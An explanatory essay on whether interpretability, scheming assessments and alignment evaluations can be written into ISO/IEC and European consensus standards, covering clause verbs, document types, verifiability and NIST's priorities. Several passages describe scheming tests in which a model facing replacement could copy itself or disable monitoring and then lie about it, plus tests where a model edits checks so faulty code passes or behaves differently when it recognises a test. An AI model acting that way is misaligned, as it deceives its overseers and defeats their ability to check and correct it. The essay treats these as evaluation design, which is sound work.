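# Whether interpretability, scheming assessments and alignment evaluations can enter consensus standards

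## What consensus standards are and which safety methods are in question

A consensus standard is a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, and that a recognised body has approved after the participants reached agreement. Standards specify the pitch of a screw thread and the load a ladder must bear, for example, and committees have been writing them for artificial intelligence for some years. Over the same period, AI safety researchers have developed interpretability methods, which examine the inside of a model, scheming assessments, which test whether it deceives the people who run it, and alignment evaluations, which measure whether it tends to act as its developers intend. Whether these methods belong in a consensus standard is an open question, because standards bodies expect a method to be stable, specified and checkable, and these have no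 settled procedures yet.

Suppose a committee is drafting a standard on the safety of advanced AI systems, and one delegation proposes that, before releasing a model, the developer "shall" have an independent assessor carry out an interpretability audit, meaning an examination of the model's internal workings. Another member asks what the assessor would do, what result would count as a failure, and whether a second assessor would reach the same verdict. The committee can accept the clause, replace "shall" with a weaker verb, move the text to an annex, ask for a different kind of clause, or leave the subject out. Because of how standards work, these options have quite different consequences.

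### Who writes a standard, and whom it binds

*A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition of a standard from a 2004 vocabulary by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The plan describes a system that the private sector leads, in which the federal government, including NIST, participates alongside companies, academics, civil society groups and foreign governments. "Consensus" here means general agreement without sustained opposition on matters of substance, and does not require unanimity.

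The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, which take part through technical committees. Their joint subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC handle AI through their Joint Technical Committee 21.

According to Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives (2021), which sets the rules for drafting standards, a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it, but a law or contract can create that obligation by referring to it. Most standards therefore depend on voluntary adoption, and in NIST's view, organisations will adopt a standard if they find it implementable and useful.

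A committee has two kinds of text at its disposal. Normative text contains what a user has to do in order to claim conformity, together with the standard's formal recommendations. Informative text explains, illustrates or supplies background, and nobody can be non-conforming with it. Within these, the verb carries the force of the sentence, and ISO/IEC prescribe which verb goes with which force so that users can tell a duty from a suggestion. The proposed audit clause could take any of four forms:

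| Verb | What it expresses | The audit clause in that form | A developer who skips the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| shall | Requirement | The developer shall have an independent assessor audit the model's internal workings before release. | Cannot claim conformity |
| should | Recommendation | The developer should have an independent assessor audit the model's internal workings before release. | Can claim conformity, having passed over a recommended course |
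| may | Permission | The developer may submit an interpretability audit as part of its evidence. | Can claim conformity |
| can | Possibility or capability | An interpretability audit can help to identify the cause of a fault. | Has no duty to breach |

The word "must" is not in the table because drafters reserve it for constraints from outside the standard, such as a law of nature or a country's particular conditions. The Directives give the example that buildings in Japan must withstand earthquakes.

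In standards, "non-binding" and "informative" mean different things. A recommendation is non-binding but still normative, because the committee has agreed that the course of action is particularly suitable. Changing "shall" to "should" in an audit requirement would make the audit optional but keep the committee's endorsement. An informative annex describing how some laboratories carry out such audits would neither require nor endorse them.

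Even non-binding text can have effects outside the committee. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in *KANBrief*, a German periodical on occupational safety and standardisation, warned that judges and contractual partners might still conclude that a firm knew of such content and had to observe it. They advised committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider leaving the material out. They described what a court could do but did not show that courts regularly do it. Still, the warning is relevant to any committee that hopes to mention an audit without consequences.

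### How a voluntary text gains legal weight

Voluntary standards can most clearly gain legal effect in the European Union, where the AI Act places binding obligations on providers of AI systems. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) describe the process in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that specifies the legal provisions to be supported, the target dates and the type of document. Once they accept, their joint committee and its working groups prepare a draft. The Z annex maps the standard's requirements to particular provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping. The draft then goes to the national standards bodies for comment and a formal vote. The adopted text becomes a harmonised standard if the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

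Citation gives a harmonised standard what EU law calls the presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless someone rebuts the presumption. Providers must still comply with the law, but they may do so in other ways. The presumption changes the burden of proof, because a provider that follows the standard can point to a method whose adequacy others have already examined, while one that takes another approach has to defend it in detail. Bisconti and Galisai consider this decisive for AI, because the law specifies outcomes and processes but not how to design a system. Without standards, each provider would have to devise its own proof of adequacy, and assessors would have little basis for comparing cases.

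The audit clause matters much more in a harmonised standard. If the clause used "shall", any developer that wanted the presumption for the provisions concerned would need the audit. Perhaps more worryingly, if the audit were a poor test, a developer that passed it would still get the presumption, and an authority with doubts would first have to overcome it. This could also affect a committee outside Europe. The Vienna Agreement lets European and international bodies work on texts in parallel, and Bisconti and Galisai recommend that European standards import or reference global clauses where possible, so wording the committee agreed for another purpose could end up in a European standard.

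### The methods in question

The word "interpretability" covers two quite different activities, and the proposed clause does not distinguish them. One is explaining AI systems to the people who use them or live with their decisions. ISO/IEC (2025) call this "explainability" in TS 6254, a Technical Specification (a type of document for subjects still under development). They define a system as explainable to the extent that a particular group of people can understand why it behaves as it does. Their examples include a judge who wants to know how far to rely on a risk score in a bail case, and a doctor who is thinking of overruling an automated diagnosis because it looks atypical. An assessor of explainability might show the judge a score with its explanation and check whether she can say which facts about the defendant raised the score.

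ISO/IEC allow an explanation of this sort to be based on either a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, or a "justification", which is information sufficient to choose that decision, with no assumption about what produced it. An explanation therefore need not describe what happened inside the machine. For an end user such as a loan applicant, the specification accepts that an explanation can put ease of understanding ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings, since the applicant mostly needs to know what he could change.

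Mechanistic interpretability has the opposite priority. Its practitioners try to identify the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour, whether or not a lay person could follow the account. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by researchers then mostly at OpenAI, supplies much of the vocabulary. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, and numerical weights that connect one layer to the next. A "feature" is a neuron, or a weighted combination of neurons in a layer, that responds to some property of the input, such as a curved edge in a picture. A "circuit" is a set of features and the weights that join them. For example, features for wheels and windows might feed into a feature for cars.

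To check that a feature detects curves, an investigator can collect the pictures that make it respond most strongly, record its responses to artificial curves drawn at many angles, and rotate a picture to see whether the response fades as a neighbouring feature responds more strongly. She can also read the incoming weights to see how the network builds the detector, or set the weights by hand to see whether her version behaves like the original. In an audit of a language model, the assessor might look for a feature that is active when the model writes something false, suppress it, and see whether the false statements change as she predicted.

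In TS 6254, ISO/IEC note that some circles use "interpretability" for what they call explainability, and they decline to distinguish between the two words. A developer could therefore answer a loosely worded clause on "interpretability audits" by showing that its customers receive a readable reason with each output, even if nobody had looked inside the model. The committee would have to specify whether it means explaining outputs to customers or examining the model's internals.

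Scheming assessments test whether a model covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. A scheming model would hide what it was doing or give a false account of it, unlike a model that openly does the wrong thing because it misunderstood an instruction. Assessors usually construct a situation in which the model would benefit from hiding its actions. For example, an assessor might have a model manage files for an invented company, include a memo about its replacement by a new model the next day, and make it technically possible for the model to copy itself elsewhere or switch off a monitoring program. The assessor then reads the record of the model's actions, asks the model what it did, and compares its answer with the record.

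Alignment evaluations test whether a model tends to act as its developers intend, whereas capability evaluations test what it is able to do. A model may be able to write a fraudulent invoice but refuse whenever someone asks for one. A simple alignment evaluation might give a model several hundred programming tasks in which the honest solution is laborious and a shortcut is available, such as editing the automatic test so that faulty code passes. The assessor counts how often the model takes the shortcut and how often it admits to having done so. Scheming assessments are a type of alignment evaluation, but a standard would probably have to treat them separately because searching for concealment raises additional difficulties.

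### What a settled test looks like

Committees are used to methods of another sort. To measure the tensile strength of steel, a laboratory machines a bar to stated dimensions, grips both ends and pulls at a stated rate until the bar breaks. The tensile strength is the greatest force the bar withstood, divided by its original cross-section:

tensile strength = maximum force ÷ original cross-sectional area

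If a round steel bar 10 millimetres across, with a cross-section of about 78.5 square millimetres, withstands a greatest force of 40,000 newtons when pulled, the steel has a tensile strength of about 509 newtons per square millimetre. A second laboratory testing a bar from the same batch should get nearly the same figure, and engineers know roughly how much the two results may differ before someone has to check the machine. They also agree on how to use the figure. A bridge designer can compare it with the load she expects, so a committee can write a minimum value into a standard as a requirement, using the word "shall".

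According to Bisconti and Galisai, standardisation assumes stable methods that independent parties can specify, apply and check with consistent results. The ISO/IEC drafting rules make part of this assumption binding. They allow only requirements that someone can objectively verify, and they rule out phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. "The model shall be sufficiently interpretable" would fail for the same reason. The rules also bar requirements for a product's reliability or lifetime if no known test could confirm them in a reasonably short time.

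The delegation's proposed audit clause is a little better, because an outsider can at least verify that an audit took place, but it leaves open nearly everything that the tensile test fixes. The committee would have to settle which parts of the model the assessor examines and with which technique, how much two assessors may disagree, and what finding should stop a release. A clause on scheming or alignment would have similar gaps. Someone would have to decide which invented situations to use, how many runs are enough, and what rate of bad behaviour is too high, and there are no generally accepted answers to these questions.

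### Fields without a paradigm

Safety researchers call this condition "pre-paradigmatic", a term that comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that science in its normal periods depends on adherence to a "paradigm". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a paradigm, among other things, supplies scientists with puzzles to solve. Scientists who share a paradigm can do detailed work because they already agree on what they are studying and what success would look like. A field lacks that agreement until it acquires its first paradigm. Kuhn's example was the study of light before Newton, when several schools competed, most of them with some variant of an ancient Greek theory, and no single view was generally accepted.

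Olah and colleagues found Kuhn's account of such fields "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability. They wrote that researchers in 2020 lacked consensus on what the objects of study were, which methods to use and how to evaluate results, and they quoted the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow as doubting that the field even had the right definitions. The lack of a shared way to evaluate results matters most to a standards committee, because different groups of researchers would have offered it three different kinds of test. Those with a background in deep learning tended to want a benchmark that would score interpretability methods, while those from human-computer interaction preferred user studies. Olah and colleagues favoured a third approach, borrowed from natural science, of making falsifiable claims about small parts of a network.

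That description is now more than six years old, and the group was working on image-recognition networks at the time. Hanna, an interpretability researcher, makes a similar point in a later, undated fellowship proposal about causal methods, in which an investigator alters a model's internals and observes the effect on its output. He writes that the right experiment can vary widely between research questions, and that the lack of a unified paradigm has held back adoption by non-specialists. This is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because applicants for funding have reason to stress the gap they offer to fill. NIST placed interpretability techniques among the topics that still need significant foundational work before standardisation.

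Neither Kuhn nor *Zoom In* discussed scheming assessments or alignment evaluations, so calling those pre-paradigmatic is a natural extension of the idea. Olah and colleagues did not offer the term as a reason to distrust interpretability, and they pointed out that the microscope languished for around fifty years before it took off as a scientific instrument. A standard can also sometimes do without a shared theory. Engineers measure the hardness of metals on several scales, each a convention about pressing a particular tip into the surface with a particular force. Standards for those tests work well although "hardness" has no single underlying definition. A committee needs a procedure that different people can repeat and a reason to care about the result, and both are harder, though not impossible, to find in a field without a paradigm.

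Few people have argued in print about whether these methods should enter consensus standards, and researchers who doubt a method do not necessarily oppose mentioning it in a standard. The committee considering the audit clause still has three broad options. The most cautious is to keep the methods out of standards until researchers have validated them. Another is to publish non-binding guidance early, so that laboratories can begin to work in comparable ways and the committee can revise the text as the laboratories learn. The third is to standardise the claims a developer has to support and the evidence it has to show, while letting it choose the methods.

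## The forms in which an unsettled method can enter a standard

Whichever of these options the committee prefers, it has to decide what kind of document to produce, and an International Standard is only one of several kinds. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedures for each kind, and Part 2 contains the drafting rules. ISO/IEC treat International Standards as a committee's primary duty but strongly encourage committees to consider intermediate documents too. The table lists the forms from weakest to strongest. It includes the informative annex, which is only part of a document, because an annex lets a committee mention a method without starting a separate project.

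| Form | What it may contain | Vote needed to publish | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary work item (PWI) | A title, scope and justification for study, perhaps with an outline or early draft | None, as there is no publication; a committee decision registers it | 24 months, unless it becomes a formal proposal |
| Technical Report (TR) | Information only | Simple majority | First review within five years, no maximum life |
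| Informative annex | Explanation and background | The vote on the document it belongs to | As long as that document |
| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | Requirements, recommendations and information | Simple majority | Six years at most |
| Technical Specification (TS) | Requirements, recommendations and information | Two-thirds majority | First review within five years, no maximum life |
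| International Standard | Requirements, recommendations and information | Two-thirds majority, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | First review within five years, no maximum life |

These are majorities of the "participating" members that vote, the national bodies that have signed up for active work in the committee. Other national bodies also vote on an International Standard, and their votes count towards the limit on votes against. If twenty participating members vote and nobody else does, a Technical Report or a PAS passes with 11 votes, a Technical Specification with 14 and an International Standard with 15, since six votes against would be more than a quarter. A PAS may contain a "shall", so a committee can publish a requirement with the same bare majority that it needs for a Technical Report, which cannot contain even recommendations.

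Every published document also carries a "stability date", until which users can expect it to stay the same. The committee sets the date according to the maturity of the subject and the changes it foresees, so it could choose one year for a document on scheming assessments. Before the date arrives, the committee has to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years, and ISO/IEC limit the number of confirmations only for a PAS. To keep a PAS, the committee must convert it into another type of document before its six years run out.

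A delegation that wants to keep a method under consideration without committing anyone to it might ask for a "research annex" or a "placeholder". ISO and IEC have no formal category with either name. An informative annex can serve as a research annex, and so can a Technical Report if there is a lot of material. The closest equivalent to a placeholder is a preliminary work item, which puts the subject in the committee's programme without publishing any text.

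The committee would struggle to defend an empty clause headed "Scheming assessments" that it promises to fill later, because Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives requires a document to be complete within the limits of its scope. The committee could instead plan a series, for example with vocabulary in Part 1, requirements in Part 2 and test methods in Part 3. The introduction to Part 1 can explain this structure, so readers would know that a part on test methods is planned, but not what to do in the meantime.

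### A requirement has to be verifiable

The delegation could replace its audit clause with one about the outcome it cares about: "The provider shall show that the model does not scheme." The new clause correctly uses "shall", but the drafting rules also require that a requirement be objectively verifiable, and an assessor could not verify this one objectively.

She would need to know which actions count as scheming. A model that deletes a log file and denies it when asked would presumably count. It is less clear whether a model that deletes the file and admits it would count, or one that leaves an awkward detail out of a summary. This is perhaps the easiest part to fix, since the committee could define a "concealed action" by listing what an observer can see, without settling what goes on inside the model.

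The word "show" leaves open what the provider has to produce. Some providers might offer a signed assurance from their head of safety. In a closely related case, ISO/IEC do not accept a manufacturer's guarantee in place of a reliability requirement that no quick test can confirm.

"Does not" is much harder to repair, because tests only sample a model's behaviour. If a model schemes with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who wants 95% confidence can look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

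(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 clean runs, she could rule out a rate above about 1%. Three thousand clean runs would lower that limit to 0.1%, which still allows up to a thousand cases in every million runs. Either result would apply only to situations like the ones she tested.

Committees face the same problem with physical products, since nobody can show that a chair will never break. They deal with it by specifying a test and a limit. In ISO/IEC's example of a table, a design requirement would specify four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would state how stable and strong the table has to be under given conditions. ISO/IEC want committees to specify performance whenever possible because this leaves designers free to find better solutions, though they acknowledge that it can lead to complicated, costly and lengthy testing.

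This preference counts against the original audit clause. Tests of a model's behaviour resemble tests on a finished product, whereas an interpretability audit examines how the product works inside. However, ISO/IEC accept that some fields need an inspection of the manufacturing process, and give pressure vessels as an example. A delegation could argue that advanced AI models should be treated like pressure vessels, because a test of outputs might miss a fault that an examination of the internals would reveal. That seems a reasonable argument for allowing an inspection clause in principle, but the committee would still have to write down what the inspector looks for.

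A weaker option would be to require disclosure, with a clause such as "The provider shall state the rate at which the model takes concealed actions." For complex products, where a full set of performance requirements is impractical, ISO/IEC prefer that the supplier provide a list of performance data. However, the standard must specify how the supplier measures and states any value it leaves open, so the committee would still need an agreed test. ISO/IEC also do not accept this approach for health and safety requirements. It is debatable whether a clause on scheming is a safety requirement in their sense, but a delegation that had argued for the clause on safety grounds would find it awkward to deny that it was one.

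A scheming assessment could be written in the ISO/IEC format for test methods, which has headings for, among other things, the apparatus, the choice between methods according to their accuracy, and the test report. The apparatus would be software, such as an invented company's files and the tools that the model can use. ISO/IEC rules let a committee attach data sets and code as electronic files when it cannot reasonably print them. ISO/IEC also prefer a separate document for any test method that applies to several types of product, so a scheming test could have its own standard, which standards for chatbots and coding agents would refer to.

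The more general aims in the Directives can support either waiting or early publication. ISO/IEC state that standards should rest on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience, which favours waiting. They also ask committees to use all available knowledge of the state of the art and to provide a framework for future technological development, and supporters of early publication can cite both aims. The verifiability rule leaves much less room for interpretation and covers every requirement, including those in a Technical Specification or a PAS.

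### The clause in each form

A preliminary work item would include the subject of the clause but not its text. The committee would record a title, perhaps "Assessment of concealed actions by AI models", a scope such as "to study existing tests and whether laboratories obtain comparable results with them", a justification, and the subgroup responsible. ISO/IEC offer this optional stage for, among other things, emerging technologies that are "not yet sufficiently mature" for later stages and for which nobody can set target dates. The committee has to review the item's market relevance and required resources regularly. If the item has not reached the proposal stage after 24 months, it is automatically removed from the programme. Two years may be too short for the underlying research, but the committee could use them to agree on terms and find out who can do the work.

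In a Technical Report, the clause would become a description: "Some developers test for scheming by giving a model a task and a reason to hide how it completes it. A model can behave differently if it recognises the test." Both sentences are acceptable because the first states a fact and the second a possibility. ISO/IEC rules do not allow a Technical Report to contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, so the committee could not add that developers "should" run such tests or "may" submit the results as evidence. The rules also exclude anything that implies the text is normative, so "responsible developers always test for scheming" would be suspect even though it contains no forbidden verb.

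ISO/IEC intend Technical Reports for material such as surveys of the national bodies, information on other organisations' work, and accounts of the state of the art. A committee could use one to compare how laboratories build their invented situations, how many runs they carry out and what they count as concealment. Starting the report requires a simple majority and experts from at least four participating members, or five if the committee has 17 or more. The draft then goes to an eight-week ballot. ISO/IEC also let a committee use a Technical Report to give the rationale for requirements in a related International Standard, so the comparison could later support a binding clause.

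An informative annex supplements the body of a standard. The body might require the provider to test the model's behaviour before release and record the methods and results. The annex could then read, "These tests can include situations in which the model would benefit from concealing its actions", followed by examples. An assessor could check that the record exists, but could not fault the provider for leaving the examples out of its tests. The label "informative" under the annex's heading matters because annexes can also be normative, and a requirement in a normative annex is as binding as one in the body.

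The annex passes or fails with the standard that contains it. A delegation that dislikes four pages on scheming has to decide whether to vote against the whole standard because of them, which could help an unsettled method get in. Being part of a larger standard also makes the pages harder to update. ISO/IEC allow the quick correction procedure only for errors and ambiguities, not for information that has become outdated. The committee would need an amendment or a revision, and after two amendments it has to publish a new edition. For documents that need frequent changes, it can ask for a maintenance agency (a body that keeps part of a standard current) or publish the standard as a database. Either might suit a collection of test situations.

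A PAS can use the word "shall", and the verifiability rule applies in full. The original clause would fail that rule, but the committee could write: "The provider shall run each scenario in Annex A 100 times under the conditions in Clause 7, and shall report the number of runs in which the model took a concealed action as defined in 3.4." An assessor can check this from the records or by repeating the runs. Unlike the original clause, this one does not require the provider to show that the model does not scheme, and the provider would conform even if the model took a concealed action in every run. The number 100 is an illustration, and the committee would have to justify the number it chose.

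ISO/IEC allow a PAS when there is an urgent market need. The committee's own experts can draft it, or the committee can adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. In the second case, the chair can decide to start the ballot, which lasts eight weeks. A research institute's published protocol for testing models could therefore become an ISO/IEC document fairly quickly, with its requirements intact, if a simple majority agreed. This is the easiest way for an unsettled method to enter an ISO/IEC document as a requirement. The main safeguard is that the document lapses after six years unless the committee converts it to another type of document.

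The same wording would fit a Technical Specification, though it would need more support. Starting a new project requires a two-thirds majority and a commitment of experts, and publication requires another two-thirds majority. ISO/IEC describe a Technical Specification as a document that might later become an International Standard but cannot yet, for instance because the subject is still under technical development or because consensus is in doubt. Both reasons would apply to scheming assessments and mechanistic interpretability.

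Committees may also publish competing Technical Specifications, as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard. Researchers would therefore not have to agree first on how to evaluate interpretability. One specification could require methods to be scored against a benchmark, and another could require predictions about the effect of changing a model's internals. Users could gain experience with both, but customers would have difficulty comparing products whose makers had chosen different specifications.

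If a committee cannot resolve the technical issues in a planned International Standard in time, or the draft fails a vote, ISO/IEC allow the committee to take the text forward as a Technical Specification instead. A Technical Specification on scheming could therefore be a deliberate first step or a fallback from a planned International Standard, and readers could not easily tell which from the document type alone.

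For an International Standard, the committee could keep the reporting clause, but a delegation that wanted assurance about the model itself would press for a limit: "In the test specified in Clause 7, the model shall take a concealed action in no more than 1 of 300 runs." This limit is verifiable and is the closest equivalent to a minimum strength for steel, but it is a much narrower statement than "the model does not scheme". The committee would have to explain why one in 300 is acceptable and why behaviour in the chosen situations is evidence of behaviour elsewhere. It cannot answer those questions from the drafting rules, and a clause could satisfy the rules while measuring something unimportant.

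Under the full procedure, a proposal normally goes to a 12-week ballot, followed by at least eight weeks of comments on a committee draft, 12 weeks of voting on an enquiry draft and six weeks of voting on the final draft. These periods total at least 38 weeks, excluding the time spent drafting and answering comments, though a committee can sometimes skip a stage. ISO/IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard.

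A committee can put a project on hold for interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories apply the same method and compare their results, and the time on hold does not count toward the project's three-year limit. The committee could use this time to find out whether independent assessors reach the same verdict on a model. The laboratories would still need some agreed procedure to apply before testing began.

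Opponents could not necessarily stop such a project. Under ISO/IEC rules, the committee's leadership judges whether there is consensus, and sustained opposition is not a right of veto. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve the opposition but does not have to succeed. Researchers who considered scheming assessments premature could slow the work, and those with a national delegation behind them could vote against the draft, but they would need enough votes to defeat it.

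### The European counterparts

CEN and CENELEC have a similar range of documents. Their European Standard corresponds to the International Standard, and they also publish Technical Specifications and Technical Reports. Their closest equivalent to a PAS is a workshop agreement, which participants in an open workshop approve outside the normal committee procedure. ISO and IEC also have an International Workshop Agreement, with the same six-year limit as a PAS.

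In Europe, the choice of form also has a legal consequence, because only a European Standard can become a harmonised standard. A provider that followed a European Technical Specification on scheming would not gain the presumption of conformity. This may be a reason for a committee that distrusts the method to choose a Technical Specification. The committee could gain experience with a "shall" requirement without giving that presumption to providers that pass the test.

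European committees currently have little time to experiment. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have key standards for the AI Act available by the fourth quarter of 2026. They asked their joint AI committee to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Under this pressure, the experts would probably hesitate to add a clause whose central term still needs a definition.

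### How ISO/IEC handled explainability

SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, has already taken one group of still-developing methods through this system to produce TS 6254, the specification on explainability. ISO/IEC published the first edition in September 2025 and sells it for 204 Swiss francs, but the table of contents, definitions and opening pages are free. The document appeared about ten months after the due date of 11 November 2024 given in a public project record. Standards projects run late for many reasons, so the delay alone is weak evidence that the subject was too immature.

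The introduction gives better evidence of how settled the subject was. ISO/IEC write that industry and academia are still exploring emerging methods and that the field suffers from inconsistent terminology. SC 42 therefore described and classified the methods without selecting one. The document gives guidance on which approaches suit which purposes, and its taxonomy is expressly non-exhaustive. A Technical Specification may contain requirements, but the freely available overview and opening pages on stakeholders contain description and advice and do not require developers to use any particular method. However, ISO/IEC suggest that stakeholders can use the listed approaches to comply with regulation, which gives the descriptive text some practical weight.

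The document begins with what different groups want from an explanation, including developers, auditors and the people a decision affects. It then covers explainability at each stage of an AI system's life, from planning to retirement, and includes a section on evaluating the part of the system that produces explanations. Another clause classifies explanations by properties such as completeness, depth and the audience's expertise, and by forms such as numeric, visual or textual.

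The clause on methods takes up about 25 pages, over a third of the document. It covers empirical analysis, such as studying a system's errors, and "post hoc" methods, which analyse a model after training to explain a single decision or how the model works in general. It also covers models whose structure people can read directly, and systems designed to produce a rationale along with their answer. Three informative annexes follow, including Annex A on related concepts and Annex B, which illustrates the properties of the methods.

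Annex C, "Concerns and limitations", runs to about four pages in the paid part of the document. ISO/IEC state in the overview that their discussion of stakeholders' objectives is subject to the concerns in Annex C, so a careful reader will know to look there. But the annex is informative, which means it sets no requirements. If a committee writing a similar document on scheming considered some limitation of a test essential, such as a limit on what a clean result proves, it would do better to put a verifiable condition in the main text, for example by requiring every test report to list the situations covered.

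Mechanistic interpretability does not appear in the table of contents or among the definitions, but the contents do include ablation, which mechanistic researchers routinely use. In machine learning, ablation means removing part of a system and observing what changes. ISO/IEC define a post hoc explanation as one that comes from analysing a model after its training or development, and an account of a model's internal circuits would meet that definition if people could understand it. A revision could therefore add mechanistic methods without rebuilding the whole taxonomy.

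Some of the vocabulary would cause problems, though. In TS 6254, a "feature" is a measurable property of an object or event, such as a loan applicant's income, and a feature-based explanation relates a model's behaviour to its inputs. Olah and colleagues use the word for something inside the network. If an auditor asked for "the features behind the decision" to refuse a loan, one laboratory could correctly list the applicant's details and another could correctly list patterns inside the network.

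Two other definitions from SC 42 go some way towards something testable. ISO/IEC define "behavioural accuracy" as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions. They define "simulatability" as people's ability to apply the information mentally and arrive at the output. A laboratory could test either by giving volunteers the explanations for 50 loan decisions and calculating the percentage of decisions they predict correctly. The definitions identify a quantity that two laboratories could both measure, although they do not set a pass mark.

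Such a score would not be enough for the interpretability audit that the delegation first proposed, because an explanation under TS 6254 need not reflect what produced the decision. Volunteers could predict every loan decision from a simple rule about income even if the model was using the applicant's postcode, as long as both gave the same results in the cases tested. The difference between the explanation and the actual cause matters for a model that behaves well under test and badly elsewhere. ISO/IEC also note that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible, so access to all of a large language model's weights would not by itself make the model meet the definition of intrinsic interpretability.

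TS 6254 shows that a committee can agree on a substantial document while methods are still changing. It is less useful as a precedent for a "shall" clause on scheming, because its published scope is to describe methods and guide the choice between them. A similar document on scheming could define concealed actions, classify the available tests and explain when each is suitable. It could do all this without specifying what result should stop a release.

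### New projects in 2026

ISO's list of new work items for April 2026 includes a proposal for a Technical Specification, 27116-1, on a "framework for multipurpose evaluation" (ISO, 2026). It comes from a working group of SC 27, the subcommittee for information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection. It is an example of a committee proposing a Technical Specification for an evaluation framework from the outset, although the project concerns security and privacy and its title does not refer to scheming, alignment or mechanistic interpretability.

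These lists can reveal a project devoted to one of the methods if its title uses a recognisable term. They are less useful for finding an annex or a single clause in a broader standard on AI testing, where an unsettled method might well appear first. A committee might also give a project on these subjects a title that few AI safety researchers would recognise, since "interpretability" already falls under "explainability" in TS 6254 and "alignment" has several meanings in engineering.

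## The case for waiting until the methods are validated

A committee that doubts these methods can decline to start projects on them until researchers have shown that they work. NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards gives detailed reasons for waiting. The plan covers AI standards in general and does not propose excluding any particular safety method, so this section applies its reasoning to interpretability, scheming assessments and alignment evaluations.

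According to NIST, new standards usually rest on research and practical experience, and organisations are more likely to adopt standards that do. A standard that gets ahead of the science may be unhelpful, counterproductive or even "technically incoherent". NIST expects organisations will probably not adopt such a standard voluntarily. If they do, or if a government mandates it, the standard can impede innovation and bring little benefit.

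Suppose a committee required developers to keep the "deceptive features" inside a model below a stated level of activity. If two laboratories examined the same model and identified different features as deceptive, the requirement might be incoherent, because its limit would not apply to any definite quantity. A developer could pass at one laboratory and fail at the other even if neither laboratory had made a mistake.

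### Where NIST placed the methods

NIST sorted possible topics for standards into three tiers, using four criteria:

- whether experts have identified a well-defined need for an international standard
- whether global participation would improve the standard or its adoption
- whether timely delivery would increase its impact
- whether the scientific work exists, or could be developed, to make the standard technically robust

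Only the last of these is about the maturity of the science, so a topic could rank low because few people wanted a standard on it. NIST accepted that standards on interpretability and explainability would be helpful, but put them in the bottom tier because the science was missing. Researchers had proposed many techniques but had not established empirically how useful each one was for different purposes. NIST also asked people discussing such standards to consider whether ordinary testing and transparency could bring similar benefits, which gives a committee another reason to wait.

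This ranking is only indirect evidence about the audit clause. NIST used "interpretability" to mean helping people understand how to act on a system's output, and "explainability" to mean information about how a system makes its decisions. Mechanistic interpretability would count as explainability under that definition, but NIST was mainly discussing how to help users and affected people make sense of outputs.

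Scheming assessments and alignment evaluations belong to testing, which NIST placed in the top tier, as urgently needed and ready. However, NIST did not consider every part of testing ready. It saw a strong scientific basis for tests for bias and for methods that apply across many kinds of evaluation. It wanted more work on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), on measuring how well safeguards work, and on which testing approaches are most effective for safety risks. A scheming assessment resembles red-teaming and addresses a safety risk, so it would fall among the less mature parts of testing, and a delegation that cited only the overall rating would give the committee the wrong impression.

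A shared set of test situations would rank lower still. NIST put test datasets in the middle tier because a committee cannot settle on a dataset until people agree on what to test and how.

### What has changed since 2024

NIST reissued the plan in April 2025 with only minor editorial updates. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of NIST webinar slides from March 2026, still places interpretability and explainability in the bottom tier. In the same slides, NIST invited people to help form coalitions to "push back on ill-founded work" in standards bodies. The repeated ranking is weak evidence that anyone has reassessed it, though, and NIST's own attempt to draft a testing standard is more informative.

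This attempt is part of NIST's Zero Drafts pilot, in which the agency prepares a thorough first draft and submits it to a standards body. The pilot takes only topics with a "science-backed body of work". NIST's *Outline* (2025) for the testing draft covers definitions, the limits of different kinds of evaluation, and what an organisation needs in place to evaluate a system well. It puts specific methods in an appendix, which lists the inputs, strengths and limitations of each. NIST explained that the field was "developing too rapidly" for a specific, technical standard, and that some methods lacked maturity. By the end of July 2026, the testing draft was still an outline, although the pilot's other draft, on documentation, was open for public comment.

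TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, welcomed the decision to offer a framework rather than mandate prescriptive methods. Its members include leading AI developers, which would have to follow any mandated methods, so its support is better evidence of what industry prefers than of the state of the science.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models for the US government, has been similarly cautious. In January 2026 it released draft guidance on automated benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that software runs and scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Benchmarks are among the simpler kinds of evaluation, and developers of tests for concealment have to solve the same problems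 and several more.

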